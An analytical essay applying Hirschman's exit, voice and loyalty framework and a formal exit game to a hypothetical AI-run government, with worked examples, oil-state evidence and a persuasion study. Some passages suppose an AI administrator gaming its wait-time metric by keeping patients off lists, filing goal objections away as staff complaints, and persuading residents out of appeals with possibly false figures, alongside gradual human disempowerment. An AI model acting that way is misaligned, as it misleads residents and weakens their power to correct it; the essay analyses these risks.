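# Exit rights and competing jurisdictions as checks on an automated government's goals

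## What do exit, voice and loyalty mean, and what is an automated government?

Exit and voice are the two main ways people respond to an organisation or government that has disappointed them. Exit means leaving it, and voice means trying to change it from inside, for example by voting, complaining or protesting. The economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) drew the distinction in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a short 1970 book about how firms, organisations and states decline and what can bring them back. Social scientists have since used it to study emigration, political parties, protest movements and the workplace. Hirschman had himself left Berlin for Paris in 1933, about two months after Hitler became chancellor, and he later helped refugees escape from occupied France before leaving Europe.

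People living under an automated government, one in which AI systems make or carry out most administrative decisions, would face the same choice. Those who reject its goals can vote, complain and protest, or they can move elsewhere. It is hard to say in advance which would restrain the government more, and Hirschman started from a case in which leaving did no good.

### The Nigerian railway

In 1964 and 1965 Hirschman visited World Bank development projects, and in Nigeria he found a state railway that kept running badly despite competition from trucks. Trucks took freight from it even on the route that carried peanuts hundreds of miles from the north of the country to the ports, a distance at which a railway should have the advantage. Standard economics predicts that a firm in this position will either improve or go out of business, because it loses revenue with every customer who leaves,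 but the railway did neither.

According to Hirschman, losing customers did little harm to the railway's managers, because they could count on the national treasury to cover a deficit. Angry shippers could have caused them more trouble, since a trader with no other way of getting a crop to port has every reason to pester the ministry. But the traders who cared most about speed and reliability were also the most likely to switch to trucks, and once they had switched, they had no reason to complain. Hirschman thought that without the trucks, public anger might have been harder for the managers to ignore.

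Exit can still work in other cases. A private haulier without a treasury to cover its losses would have noticed the missing customers quickly. The case suggests that departures discipline an organisation only when they hurt the people who can fix it. The timing of departures also matters. Hirschman observed that a firm recovers best when some of its customers are alert and others are inert. The alert customers leave early, so managers learn from falling sales that something is wrong, while the inert ones keep paying, which gives managers the time and money to fix it. If every customer were alert, the firm might collapse before anybody could respond.

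### Voice, loyalty and the lazy monopoly

In a later article, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman described voice as complaining while remaining a member or customer, in the hope of improving matters. In the 1970 book, he wrote that it ranges "from faint grumbling to violent protest". Voice usually takes more effort than leaving, and often requires many people to act together, though each would rather leave the work to someone else. Some critics say the book paid too little attention to this difficulty. But voice also carries more information than exit. A railway manager can learn from a fall in freight that something has gone wrong, but he can learn from a letter of complaint which train was four hours late.

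Loyalty is the attachment that makes members slower to leave. In Hirschman's account it mostly encourages voice, because people who feel that an organisation is partly theirs will stay through a bad period and try to fix its problems. Research on workplaces suggests that loyal employees may instead keep quiet, because managers may treat anyone who raises a problem as disloyal. Some researchers have therefore added a further response, called neglect or toleration, in which the person stays, sees what is wrong and does nothing. Many residents of any state are probably in that position, and counting departures and complaints would miss them.

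Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example is a publicly funded school whose teaching gets worse. Parents who care a great deal about quality and can afford the fees move their children to private schools. Other parents notice the decline but can't pay to leave. The school loses the parents who could have identified exactly where it was failing. Because its budget doesn't depend on fees, their departure also gives the head no financial reason to act, so the school can stay bad indefinitely. Hirschman concluded that a tight monopoly, with no private schools, might be better for the school, though perhaps not for the child who would have left.

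He used the term "lazy monopoly" for an organisation in this condition. Its managers want a quiet life and have no ambition to squeeze captive customers, as monopolists are usually feared to do. They are glad when their most demanding customers find an alternative, because those who remain have less money, influence or energy for a fight. A little competition therefore suits them better than none. Rulers can use the same effect on purpose. Hirschman pointed out that powerholders in Latin America had long encouraged their critics to go into voluntary exile, and suggested that one could almost regard the region's generous practice of asylum as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

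Yet the possibility of leaving can also give voice its force. A manager who knows that a complainant could take her business away next week has a reason to listen to her today, provided that he would miss it. Hirschman (2008) writes in the dictionary entry *Exit and voice* that the two are not mutually exclusive. His 1970 book had tended to treat them as opposites, with more of one meaning less of the other. East Germany was one reason to reconsider, because in 1989 the growing number of people leaving the country led others, who meant to stay, to protest in the streets. Emigrants, too, often continue to claim a say in the affairs of the country they left. Political scientists have since built a formal game to work out when a citizen's threat to leave will change what a state does.

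People who can't leave can still have power. One standard model of elections implies that a party can ignore its most committed supporters while it courts the centre, since they have nowhere else to go. Hirschman replied that these supporters have every reason to protest inside the party as much as they can. One later reader of his book argues that citizens gain power both when exit is easy and when it is hard, and that the problem cases are in between. The lazy monopoly fits this middle range fairly well, since enough people can leave to reduce the number of critics, but too few leave to threaten the budget.

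### Automated government, its goals and its means

In an automated government, AI systems make or carry out decisions about most of the things residents deal with officials for, such as permits, benefits, inspections and hospital places. The AI administrator is the system, or set of systems, that does this work. Ministers, courts and an elected parliament may all remain in place above it. An automated government goes further than tax offices that have calculated bills by computer for decades. No country clearly fits the description yet, though the United Arab Emirates has announced a plan to bring AI agents into its government.

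An AI administrator's goals are the ends it pursues, as distinct from the means it picks. For an AI that runs a region's health service, cutting hospital waiting times could be a goal, and funding a particular clinic a means of achieving it. If a doctor shows that funding the northern clinic would shorten waits more than funding the southern one, a system that works properly will move the money. But if patients say they would rather wait longer and have more time with the doctor, evidence about clinics won't resolve their objection, because they object to the goal itself.

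The line between the two isn't sharp. One could call shorter waits a means to better health, and the choice of clinic matters a lot to the town that loses its own. A workable test is to count as the goal whatever the system holds fixed while it compares options. In the example, it compares clinics and holds the aim of shorter waits fixed, so that aim is the goal.

The goal that the system pursues can also differ from the goal in the statute. Suppose the designers built the system to minimise the average recorded wait. It could do that by funding clinics, or by tightening the rules on who may join the waiting list, since patients kept off the list do not count towards the average. The official goal would be the same in both cases, and the official figures might look better in the second.

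Governments already have ways to correct single decisions. If the system refuses a patient a place, the patient can appeal, and a reviewer can check the refusal against the rules and overturn it. Goals are harder to correct. A decision has a date, a record and an identifiable person it affects, but a goal shows up only in the pattern of thousands of decisions, each of which may look defensible alone. A patient kept off the list by the tightened rules sees only one refusal, which followed the criteria.

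The reviewer of an appeal also normally accepts the goal as given, and checks whether the decision followed the rules rather than whether the rules serve the right goal. An appeals system could therefore correct every mistake and only help the government pursue a bad goal more accurately. A successful appeal does little harm to other people, but a change of goal alters every later decision, so everyone the old goal suited has a reason to resist it.

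People tend to complain about how a policy is carried out, even when they may dislike its aim. Members of the new Chinese middle class, most of whom work for the state, do protest, for example, but they blame lower-level officials for carrying a policy out badly and avoid criticising the policy directly. Under an AI administrator, this tendency could be stronger if residents can report a wrong decision on an official form but have no form for objecting to an aim.

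Automation may also weaken a check inside government. Hirschman's scheme applies to employees as much as to customers, and human civil servants can argue against a goal or resign over it. When AI systems take over most of the work, fewer people remain who can do so. How much this matters depends on how often civil servants actually resist, which surely varies a great deal between countries.

Someone who leaves rejects the government's goals along with everything else, and unlike someone who appeals, she doesn't have to persuade a reviewer that those goals are open to question. But her departure alone doesn't show, as an appeal would, whether she objected to the health policy, the taxes or the weather.

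### Three forms of exit

Leaving a government can mean moving away, opting out while staying in place, or founding a new jurisdiction (a territory or body with its own power to make and apply rules). These options differ in how much money and effort they take and in how much of the government a person still lives under afterward.

The simplest form of exit is moving away. Scholars call it foot voting when people choose a government by moving to it. Movers exchange the old government's goals for the new one's, so moving is only as useful as the difference between them. How much people give up by moving depends on what is available nearby. In precolonial and early colonial Africa, people who disliked a change of policy often moved out of a state's reach, because there was plenty of open land where they could live about as well. Over the past hundred years that land has become harder to find,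 and protest has increasingly replaced migration.

Opting out in place means refusing an automated decision without moving, for example by asking for a human one. It is much easier than emigrating, even for a person with a job, a mortgage and elderly parents. But it mostly changes how the government pursues a goal, not the goal itself. A human official who allocates hospital places under an instruction to shorten the waiting list is working towards the same goal as the automated system was. The parents in Hirschman's school example went somewhat further by leaving a public service altogether without leaving town, but they could do so only because a private school with different aims would take their children.

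Founding a new jurisdiction, or seceding from an existing one, is the most demanding form of exit. Its modern version is the charter city, a new settlement with its own rules that people join by choice. Founders can in principle adopt goals that no existing government offers, but they need land and money. They also usually need the consent of the state whose territory they want to use, which gives that state a good deal of influence over what they found.

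All of these can protect the person who leaves, but they may not change anything for the people who stay. The Nigerian traders got their peanuts to port by truck, and the railway stayed as it was. Here, a goal is constrained only if the objections of people who reject it lead the government to change it or decide not to adopt it. An escape route that leaves the goal intact for everyone else is worth having, but it doesn't constrain the goal.

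The central question is whether the ability to leave or formal voice (votes, protest and official complaint) better constrains an AI administrator's goals. Leaving can only work as a check if other jurisdictions have governments with different goals. Under uniform AI rule, where the same AI system or systems with the same goals govern every jurisdiction, a resident could not escape a goal she objected to by moving. Even where governments differ, the strength of the check depends heavily on what a government loses when a resident leaves and whether it believes she would leave.

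## When does the threat of leaving change what a government does?

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models the threat of leaving as a game, which sets out the moves each side can make and what each side ends up with. The game is short enough to work through by hand, and it helps explain why some writers on AI worry about governments that no longer need their residents' work or taxes.

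### The moves and the payoffs

Before the game begins, the government has taken something from a citizen, for example by raising her taxes or withdrawing an allowance. The value of what it took is set to 1, and every other value in the game is relative to that.

The citizen moves first. She can leave, which is worth E to her. She can accept the loss and stay, which is worth 0. Or she can complain, which lowers her payoff by c because of the time, effort or danger involved. If she complains, the government either restores the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. Her staying is worth L to the government, on top of anything it has taken from her.

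| How the game ends | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves without complaining | E | 1 |
| She stays without complaining | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and the government restores the benefit | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the government ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the government ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

E is the citizen's total payoff from leaving, including the cost of the move, so it can be negative. Clark and colleagues use "loyalty" to mean staying and accepting what the government does, so a citizen in their game can be loyal and still bitterly resent the government.

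We can solve a game like this by starting at the end. Suppose the government has already ignored the complaint. The citizen loses c whether she leaves or stays, so she leaves if E is above zero and stays otherwise. The government can predict her choice when it receives the complaint. If she would stay, the government gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by restoring the benefit, so it ignores her. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by restoring the benefit, so it restores the benefit only when L is greater than 1. The citizen can work this out too before she decides whether to complain.

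### A nurse who loses her allowance

Suppose an automated government withdraws a nurse's housing allowance, which is worth 1 to her and saves the government 1. Complaining would reduce her payoff by 0.3. She has a job offer in a neighbouring region that would be worth 0.4 to her after moving expenses. The government values her staying at 1.5. If she complains and it ignores her, she will leave, and it will have only the 1 it saved. If it restores the allowance, she will stay and it will have 1.5, so it restores the allowance. The nurse therefore complains, because she ends up with 0.7 rather than the 0.4 she would get by leaving without complaining.

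Now suppose the government values her staying at only 0.6, and nothing about the nurse changes. The government would get 0.6 from restoring the allowance and 1 from ignoring her, so it would ignore her. She would end up with 0.1 if she complained and then left, and 0.4 if she left at once, so she would leave without complaining. Anyone who relied on the number of complaints would wrongly conclude that the cut had upset nobody.

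In the last case she has no job offer, and she looks after her parents, so leaving would make her worse off still (E = −0.2). If the government ignored her complaint she would stay, because staying would leave her at −0.3 and going at −0.5. The government can therefore ignore her without losing her, however much it needs her. Even if her staying is worth 1.5 to it, it gets 2.5 by ignoring her and 1.5 by restoring the allowance. Complaining would lower her payoff by 0.3 and change nothing, so she stays and keeps quiet. From outside she looks just like a neighbour who is happy with the government, so her silence doesn't show that she approves.

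A complaint therefore succeeds only when the citizen has a credible exit (E above 0) and the government depends on her (L above 1). Clark and colleagues point out that people who praise the power of exit usually take this dependence for granted. Customers of the Nigerian railway, for example, had a credible exit by truck, but the railway did not depend on them.

Even when both conditions hold, the citizen may leave without complaining. If the nurse's job offer were worth 0.8 to her, she would leave at once, because complaining and winning her allowance back would bring her only 0.7. The government would lose someone it would have given in to keep. This is how Clark and colleagues explain why wealthy people often leave repressive countries when they could have forced the regime to back down. Making complaints more burdensome has the same effect. If the burden of complaining were 0.7 for the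 nurse, a job offer worth only 0.4 would be enough to make her go. An automated government with a slow and confusing complaints procedure could therefore lose people it would have made concessions to keep.

### Why influence is hard to see

Clark and colleagues then let the government decide first whether to take the benefit. They also assume that complaints hurt the government. A government that depends on a citizen with a credible exit now leaves her benefit alone, because if it took the benefit it would have to give it back or lose her. It takes the benefit from citizens who can't leave, and a government that depends on nobody takes it from everyone.

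If both sides know all the numbers in this version, nobody ever complains, and the citizens with the most influence get what they want without asking. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "to be, not to be seen". Complaints are therefore a poor guide to who has power over a government.

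A population's silence also doesn't show that the government could do without it. Before 1989, most observers thought the East German regime was stable and fairly independent of its people. In May of that year, Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a credible exit for the first time since the regime built the Berlin Wall in 1961. People who had been silent for decades protested, and the party eventually gave way. Clark and colleagues read this as evidence that the regime had depended on its citizens all along, and that only the exit was new. The case fits the game well, although other things had also changed by 1989, including Moscow's willingness to support the regime.

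In practice, neither side knows exactly what the other stands to gain or lose. A government that can't tell who is able to leave may give way to people who are bluffing. Clark and colleagues find that this kind of uncertainty tends to help citizens more than governments, and they suggest that people who can't credibly threaten to leave should hide this. That could be difficult under an automated government, because an AI administrator with access to tax, property and family records could probably estimate fairly well who is able to leave. People who can't leave might then lose the protection that an ill-informed government gives them.

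### Does a complaint always need an exit behind it?

In the game, voice is worthless without exit, but Clark and colleagues use "exit" for any withdrawal of support, including voting against the government, working less and moving one's savings. The game therefore shows that a complaint needs some sanction behind it, which could be a vote at the next election rather than a threat to leave.

*Taking Voice Seriously* makes a different objection, that the game assumes the government knows everything and loses whatever the citizen gains. A government can learn something from a protest, and if it wants a growing economy or another term, what it learns may be enough to make it change course. This seems right where the government has made a mistake it would want to correct. It is less persuasive for a goal the government pursues on purpose, such as shorter hospital waits, because learning that some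 patients dislike the goal gives it no reason to stop.

The government could also lose far more by giving up a goal than the 1 it loses by restoring one nurse's allowance. Suppose that keeping a goal is worth 1,000 to the government and that each resident's staying is worth 1.5. The government would drop the goal only if at least 667 residents with credible exits were ready to leave over it, or more if dropping the goal drove other people out. Those residents would also have to make it clear that they were leaving for the same reason. Clark and colleagues assume that people have already solved the problem of acting together. That assumption matters little for one person's allowance, but getting people to act together may be most of the difficulty in changing a goal.

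### Where dependence comes from

The game doesn't specify where L comes from. It can come from political support, but Clark and colleagues also work out a version in which the government depends on a citizen's taxes. The government raises the tax on something she owns, which she can move out of its reach, though the move takes a year. If the government refuses to back down, it collects the high tax once and then nothing, whereas if it backs down, it collects the low tax every year.

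Whether the government does better by backing down or by keeping the higher tax depends on how much it values next year's money compared with this year's. Call this weight δ, where 0 means it cares only about this year and 1 means it cares about both equally. The government backs down if δ is at least 1 minus the low tax rate divided by the high one. If it had doubled the rate from 20 to 40 percent, it would back down as long as next year's money was worth at least half as much to it as this year's. A government's dependence on its taxpayers is therefore partly a matter of patience, and a government that expects to fall next month has little reason to care about their future taxes.

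A government that depends on its residents can also keep them by blocking the way out. In his 1978 article, Hirschman compared two countries that were losing people quickly. Irish emigration, mostly to Britain, reached about 15 per thousand residents a year between 1956 and 1961, its highest rate in a century. It became an election issue, and in 1958 an economic plan meant to develop the country and keep people at home went through unopposed. East Germany, which was losing people to West Germany at around the same time, built the Berlin Wall, making E negative for almost everybody. Both governments were reacting to dependence, and the game doesn't predict which response a government will choose. Irish emigration did fall in the 1960s, although Hirschman thought this might owe as much to Britain's economic troubles as to the plan.

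Some governments are glad to see people go. Many European states had banned emigration in earlier centuries, but in the nineteenth they let millions leave for America. According to Hirschman, the departures slowed the growth of crowded populations and removed many anarchists, socialists and other potential troublemakers. A study of Italy in the decade before the First World War found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. The game assumes that L is always above zero, but for a state that wants to be rid of its critics, L is in effect negative, so the state would welcome their leaving.

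Emigration may still have changed these governments, but for a different reason. Several of these countries extended the vote during those decades, and Hirschman suggested that emigration had made this safer because many of the discontented had already left. He admitted that the idea would sound farfetched to most people, and his evidence is mainly that emigration and the extension of the vote happened at the same time. If he is right, emigration helped the people who stayed because the government didn't mind losing those who left.

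### When machines do the work and pay the taxes

States have usually needed their residents for money, soldiers and staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need has done at least as much as elections to keep governments in line with what people want. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

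Kulveit and colleagues think AI could gradually remove a government's need for its residents, without any machine seizing power. If AI systems produce most of the economy's output, they also generate much of the tax revenue. If they run policing and defence, the government no longer needs the loyalty of the people who would otherwise do those jobs, and it may be able to predict and stop unrest before it spreads. If they draft and interpret the law, ordinary people may struggle to use it. Elections could continue and public services might even improve while the government had less and less reason to care what residents thought.

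Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people either because people bring in taxes and profits or because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. AI that replaces workers would weaken both reasons. They compare it to oil, which lets a government live on a resource and neglect its population, with bad results that economists call the resource curse.

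Drago and Laine would see a sign that the curse had set in if taxes on AI companies and their customers came to supply about as much of a state's revenue as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average state's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect the AI curse to be worse than the oil version, because AI doesn't run out and can replace soldiers and officials as well as workers.

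In the game, this means that L falls, even if nothing about the nurse changes. While her work and taxes made her staying worth 1.5 to the government, she could get her allowance back by complaining, and a government that foresaw this would not have taken it. Once machines do her job and her staying is worth 0.6, the government takes the allowance and she leaves without complaining. In the earlier example, the number of residents needed to shift the goal rises from 667 to 1,667.

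Her exit option might get worse as well, so automation could remove both conditions at once. E depends partly on whether other governments want her, and they have less reason to let her in if they too have machines to do the nursing. Neither paper dwells on this, but it follows from their argument.

It is unclear how soon any of this could happen. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a country that, like many, taxes labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises value added, roughly the economy's total output, by 12 percent, yet the deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of value added, mostly because income moves from wages to more lightly taxed capital. Such a government gets poorer and still relies on the people who pay income tax. The model also assumes that everyone keeps a job, so it probably understates the fiscal pressure. For the intelligence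 curse to occur, the government would also have to find a way to tax the machines.

A government may find it hard to tax the profits from AI. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), most of the lasting profit from AI comes from intellectual property, and a multinational can book that profit in whichever country it likes. A tax on robots misses this profit, though a tax on the profit itself can reach it. If the government leaves it untaxed, the AI owner in the simulation buys up about 70 percent of the country's capital. The owner could then credibly threaten to leave a government that depended on it.

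Exit would still constrain the government in that case, but in the owner's interest. Hirschman noticed something similar. Montesquieu and other eighteenth-century writers welcomed wealth that could cross borders, because a prince couldn't easily seize it and so had to govern better. By the 1970s, Hirschman thought, capital was often leaving to escape modest taxes on the rich or other social reforms.

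Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster without any real opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political backlash. This is a fair complaint, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail. A backlash has a much better chance while the government still needs workers and soldiers. Jedlička describes ways one could arise but doesn't estimate how likely it is to come early enough.

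One online commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that a stable world of idle residents and rich governments was implausible, because AI able to do every job could also make weapons. That may be so, but instability is hardly reassuring, and a government's need for its residents could fall a long way before AI could do every job.

### What oil states show

States funded by oil are the closest thing we have to governments that can do without their residents' taxes. The usual argument is that rulers who don't need to tax people don't need to bargain with them. Clark and colleagues use their game to make this prediction more precise in two ways. The effect of oil should depend on its share of government revenue, rather than on how much oil the government has. Oil should also make it harder for a dictatorship to become a democracy, but it won't necessarily undermine an existing democracy.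 They point out that Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States had established democratic institutions well before oil money arrived.

Some evidence supports the second prediction. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline. Guyana, a new oil producer, is a harder test because its democracy was already under strain. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil hasn't transformed Guyana's politics as the resource curse suggests. They trace the threats to its democracy to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country and to politicians' weak commitment to democratic rules.

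The evidence on living standards is more mixed than some of the AI literature implies. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That doesn't fit Oman. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and most people were very poor.

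Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much rulers had to fear a revolt. Regimes that had reason to fear one, as in Oman, spent their oil money on public services. If they are right, a government that doesn't need taxes can still depend on its residents, because it needs them not to rise up. On their account, Oman funded services such as clinics because its rulers feared voice, and exit played little part. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people under an automated government. They argue that a ruler who gives way under threat can take the concessions back later, and that AI surveillance would let the state spot most threats early.

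I wouldn't rely too heavily on any of these studies here. Most of them are about whether a country became more or less democratic, not whether its government changes course when people leave. Researchers also measure oil wealth in different ways, and some results that looked solid at first have not held up. Oil states also still need people to do almost everything except produce the revenue. If AI takes over the police and the civil service as well as producing the revenue, its effect on a dictatorship could be considerably stronger than oil's.

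The oil record is more encouraging for countries that already have working institutions, and it suggests that they should act early. Clark and colleagues explain that rulers sometimes accept limits on their power while they still want investors' money, because investors who suspect that the government will need them less in future don't trust its promises. Similarly, residents of a country that is automating its government can demand binding rules while it still needs their work and taxes, but they may get nowhere if they wait.

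*Position* makes a related case for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. It proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process. The tax would raise money, but it would also make the government less dependent on its residents for income, which is the problem the paper sets out to solve. How the government is required to spend the money matters at least as much as who pays the tax.

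### Making residents matter to the budget or the goals

A law could make a government depend on its residents again by tying its budget to their number. Suppose a national treasury pays each region's AI administrator a fixed sum for each resident and stops paying when that person leaves. If the nurse's staying is worth only 0.6 to her region, any payment above 0.4 takes the total past 1, and her complaint works again. The Nigerian railway, by contrast, received treasury money whether or not customers used it. A flat payment also has an advantage over taxes, because a poor resident brings in as much as a rich one.

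A resident with an expensive illness may cost a region more than it is paid for him, so the region would gain from his departure unless the payment rose with his needs. An administrator that loses money with every departure also has a reason to make leaving difficult, as East Germany did. A national treasury can hold a region to the scheme, but nobody pays the national government for its residents. Courts and voters would have to keep the rule in place nationally, so exit from the regions would depend on voice at the national level.

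A human government depends on its residents mostly because of its circumstances, but designers could instead make residents part of an AI administrator's goals. If those goals counted how many people live in the jurisdiction, each departure would lower the administrator's score. Exit would then constrain it much as it would under the budget rule, but only for as long as the designers left the constraint in.

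They could also have the administrator count how well residents are doing. In the game, this means adding each resident's gains and losses, multiplied by a weight w, to the administrator's own payoff. Restoring the allowance of the nurse who can't leave costs the administrator 1 and adds w, so it restores the allowance if w is above 1. For the nurse with a job offer, whose staying is worth 0.6, it does so if w is above two-thirds.

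If the weight is between two-thirds and 1, the threat of leaving still gets the nurse with an offer her allowance back, but it doesn't help the nurse without one. Above 1, the administrator has no reason to withdraw either allowance, so both nurses keep theirs whether or not they can leave. I think it would be a mistake to call this a success for exit, because the weight protects them. They therefore depend on the people who set the weight and on whatever stops those people from lowering it.

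Residents also depend on how the system measures their welfare. If it judged patients' health by waiting times, even giving their welfare enormous weight would not help those who wanted longer appointments. Their departure would change the system's goal only if someone with authority over that goal took it as a sign that the measure was wrong.

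## Does leaving work better than voting and protest?

Ilya Somin, an American legal scholar, has argued for more than a decade that people choose governments better by moving than by voting. In a large electorate, a single ballot almost never decides the result, so a voter who spends her weekend comparing the parties' health policies will almost certainly get the same government as if she hadn't. She therefore has little reason to inform herself. Somin calls this "rational ignorance" because even intelligent voters with plenty of information available can reasonably remain uninformed.

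Somin (*Reason*, 2026) cites decades of surveys in support. In most polls, fewer than half of American adults can name the three branches of their government, and voters often don't know which officials are responsible for which issues. They also tend to misjudge the political information they do have, and a voter's mistake almost never changes what happens to her.

Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, argues that moving gives a person more political freedom than voting does, and more reason to choose carefully, because she will live in the place she picks. He adds that a federal system will often offer her a wider range of options than her ballot does. In *Foot Voting, Political Ignorance, and Constitutional Design* (2012), he counts this as an advantage of writing decentralisation into a constitution.

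The difference in incentives could be large, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one health policy is worth £2,000 a year more to a resident than another. If her ballot has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding which policy her region adopts, voting for the right one is worth a fifth of a penny a year to her. Now suppose she is choosing between two regions, one with each policy, and an evening's research would raise her chance of picking the better one from 50% to 75%. The research is worth £500 a year to her.

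The gap shrinks if voters care about other people. If the better policy is worth £2,000 to each of two million residents, £4 billion is at stake, and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the vote is worth £4,000 in total. For a voter who gives her neighbours' gains a tenth of the weight of her own, choosing well is worth about £400, which isn't far from the mover's £500. The surveys suggest that most voters don't behave as if they had made this calculation, though people may be ignorant of politics for other reasons.

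A bigger difficulty is that moving settles where a person lives, but not what the government she left will do next. In the example from the previous section, a government would give up a goal only if at least 667 residents were ready to leave over it, so one resident leaving alone would change nothing. Her departure may have hardly more effect on the goal than her vote. Somin (2012) is mainly interested in political freedom, defined as people's ability to choose the regime they live under. His argument gives fairly good support to the claim that moving provides this freedom, but much less to the claim that exit disciplines governments. He also accepts that people shouldn't make every decision by foot voting.

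His point about information may matter more under an automated government, whose goals are hard to see. If a health service shortens its recorded waits by keeping patients off the list, a voter who glances at the official figures would probably be satisfied. Someone with a bad hip who is thinking of moving there has a good reason to ring a few local patients first, and would soon find out. But many people move for a job or a cheaper house and don't look into the hospitals.

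### Exit for people without a voice

Hirschman criticised economists who regarded politics as a clumsy substitute for taking one's business elsewhere. Levine's *Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* quotes his response to the phrase "cumbrous political channels", in which he asks what democracy is if not "the digging, the use, and hopefully the slow improvement of these very channels". Levine adds that if exit is the only way to improve, organisations are like species in a Darwinian struggle, where each goes on doing what it does and those that lose their members die off. He calls this wasteful and slow. It would be slower still for governments, which rarely disappear. A region that lost a tenth of its people would probably still have the same administrator pursuing the same goal.

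Departures also don't show why people left. If an AI administrator tells hospitals to shorten appointments to cut waiting times, and 5,000 people leave the region that year, it can't tell who left because of six-minute appointments and who left because rents went up. It could ask them, but they have little reason to answer a government they no longer live under.

Exit requires much less of the person who uses it, though. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, points out that democratic theory mostly assumes people have power through membership and an effective voice, and often dismisses exit as something for markets. He argues that a right and a real capacity to leave can empower people with little effort on their part, especially those without a voice. A foreign resident may have no vote, and a member of a small minority can vote all her life without ever being on the winning side. Even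 a formal right to speak is of little use to someone who can't put a case together, whereas a person can leave without being eloquent or persuading anyone to join in.

Exit works best when leaving is easy, and leaving a country seldom is. Switching clinics, schools or agencies inside a democracy may take only an afternoon, and the person who switches keeps her vote. An automated government that let patients choose among clinics with different aims would give some power to people who had never filled in a complaint form. But a patient who has found a clinic she likes has less reason to use her vote, or any other means, to improve the one she left. Hirschman found the same weakness in schools and railways.

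### Complaining to a machine

Voice, meaning voting, protest and complaint, could become more effective under an AI administrator. A human ministry that receives 40,000 letters about hospitals may read a sample and reply with a form letter. An AI system could read them all and notice that 9,000 of them, filed as complaints about 300 different doctors, object to short appointments. A person reviewing the letters one at a time would miss this pattern, which shows that the writers share an objection to one of the government's goals.

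The same system could also file the 9,000 letters under "staff conduct", send each patient an apology and close the cases. It needn't be dishonest to do this, since its designers may have given it no category for bad goals. Or it could write back to the patients and argue with them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems argue, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

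The human side was strong. It included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, against the control | AI's lead over them, in points |
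|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

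The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were very poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

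A patient who complains about a six-minute appointment could therefore get an instant reply full of figures showing how shorter waits have helped people like her. Some of the figures may be correct, and she may be right to change her mind. But the experiments suggest that false figures might be about as persuasive. A rule limiting the length and speed of official replies would be one simple protection, since those limits closed the gap in the experiment.

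The participants were paid volunteers discussing an assigned topic, and someone with a grievance might be much harder to persuade. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), and the patient knows her own appointment better than anyone. The lead was larger among people who disagreed at the outset, as she probably would, although people who already agreed had less room to move.

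The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. So one conversation is unlikely to reconcile people to a goal they dislike. But if the patient has 30 days to appeal, an argument that wears off after 60 may be enough to prevent the appeal. An administrator also deals with the same residents year after year, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

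Elections are harder to manage in this way, because a ballot counts whether or not the administrator reads it. A vote can also remove the people who set the goal, which neither a complaint nor a departure can do. This works only if elected politicians still have authority over the AI administrator's goals. A government could also use the same persuasive systems on voters before an election. They would be well suited to persuading the badly informed voters Somin describes, since AI's lead was larger among people who knew less.
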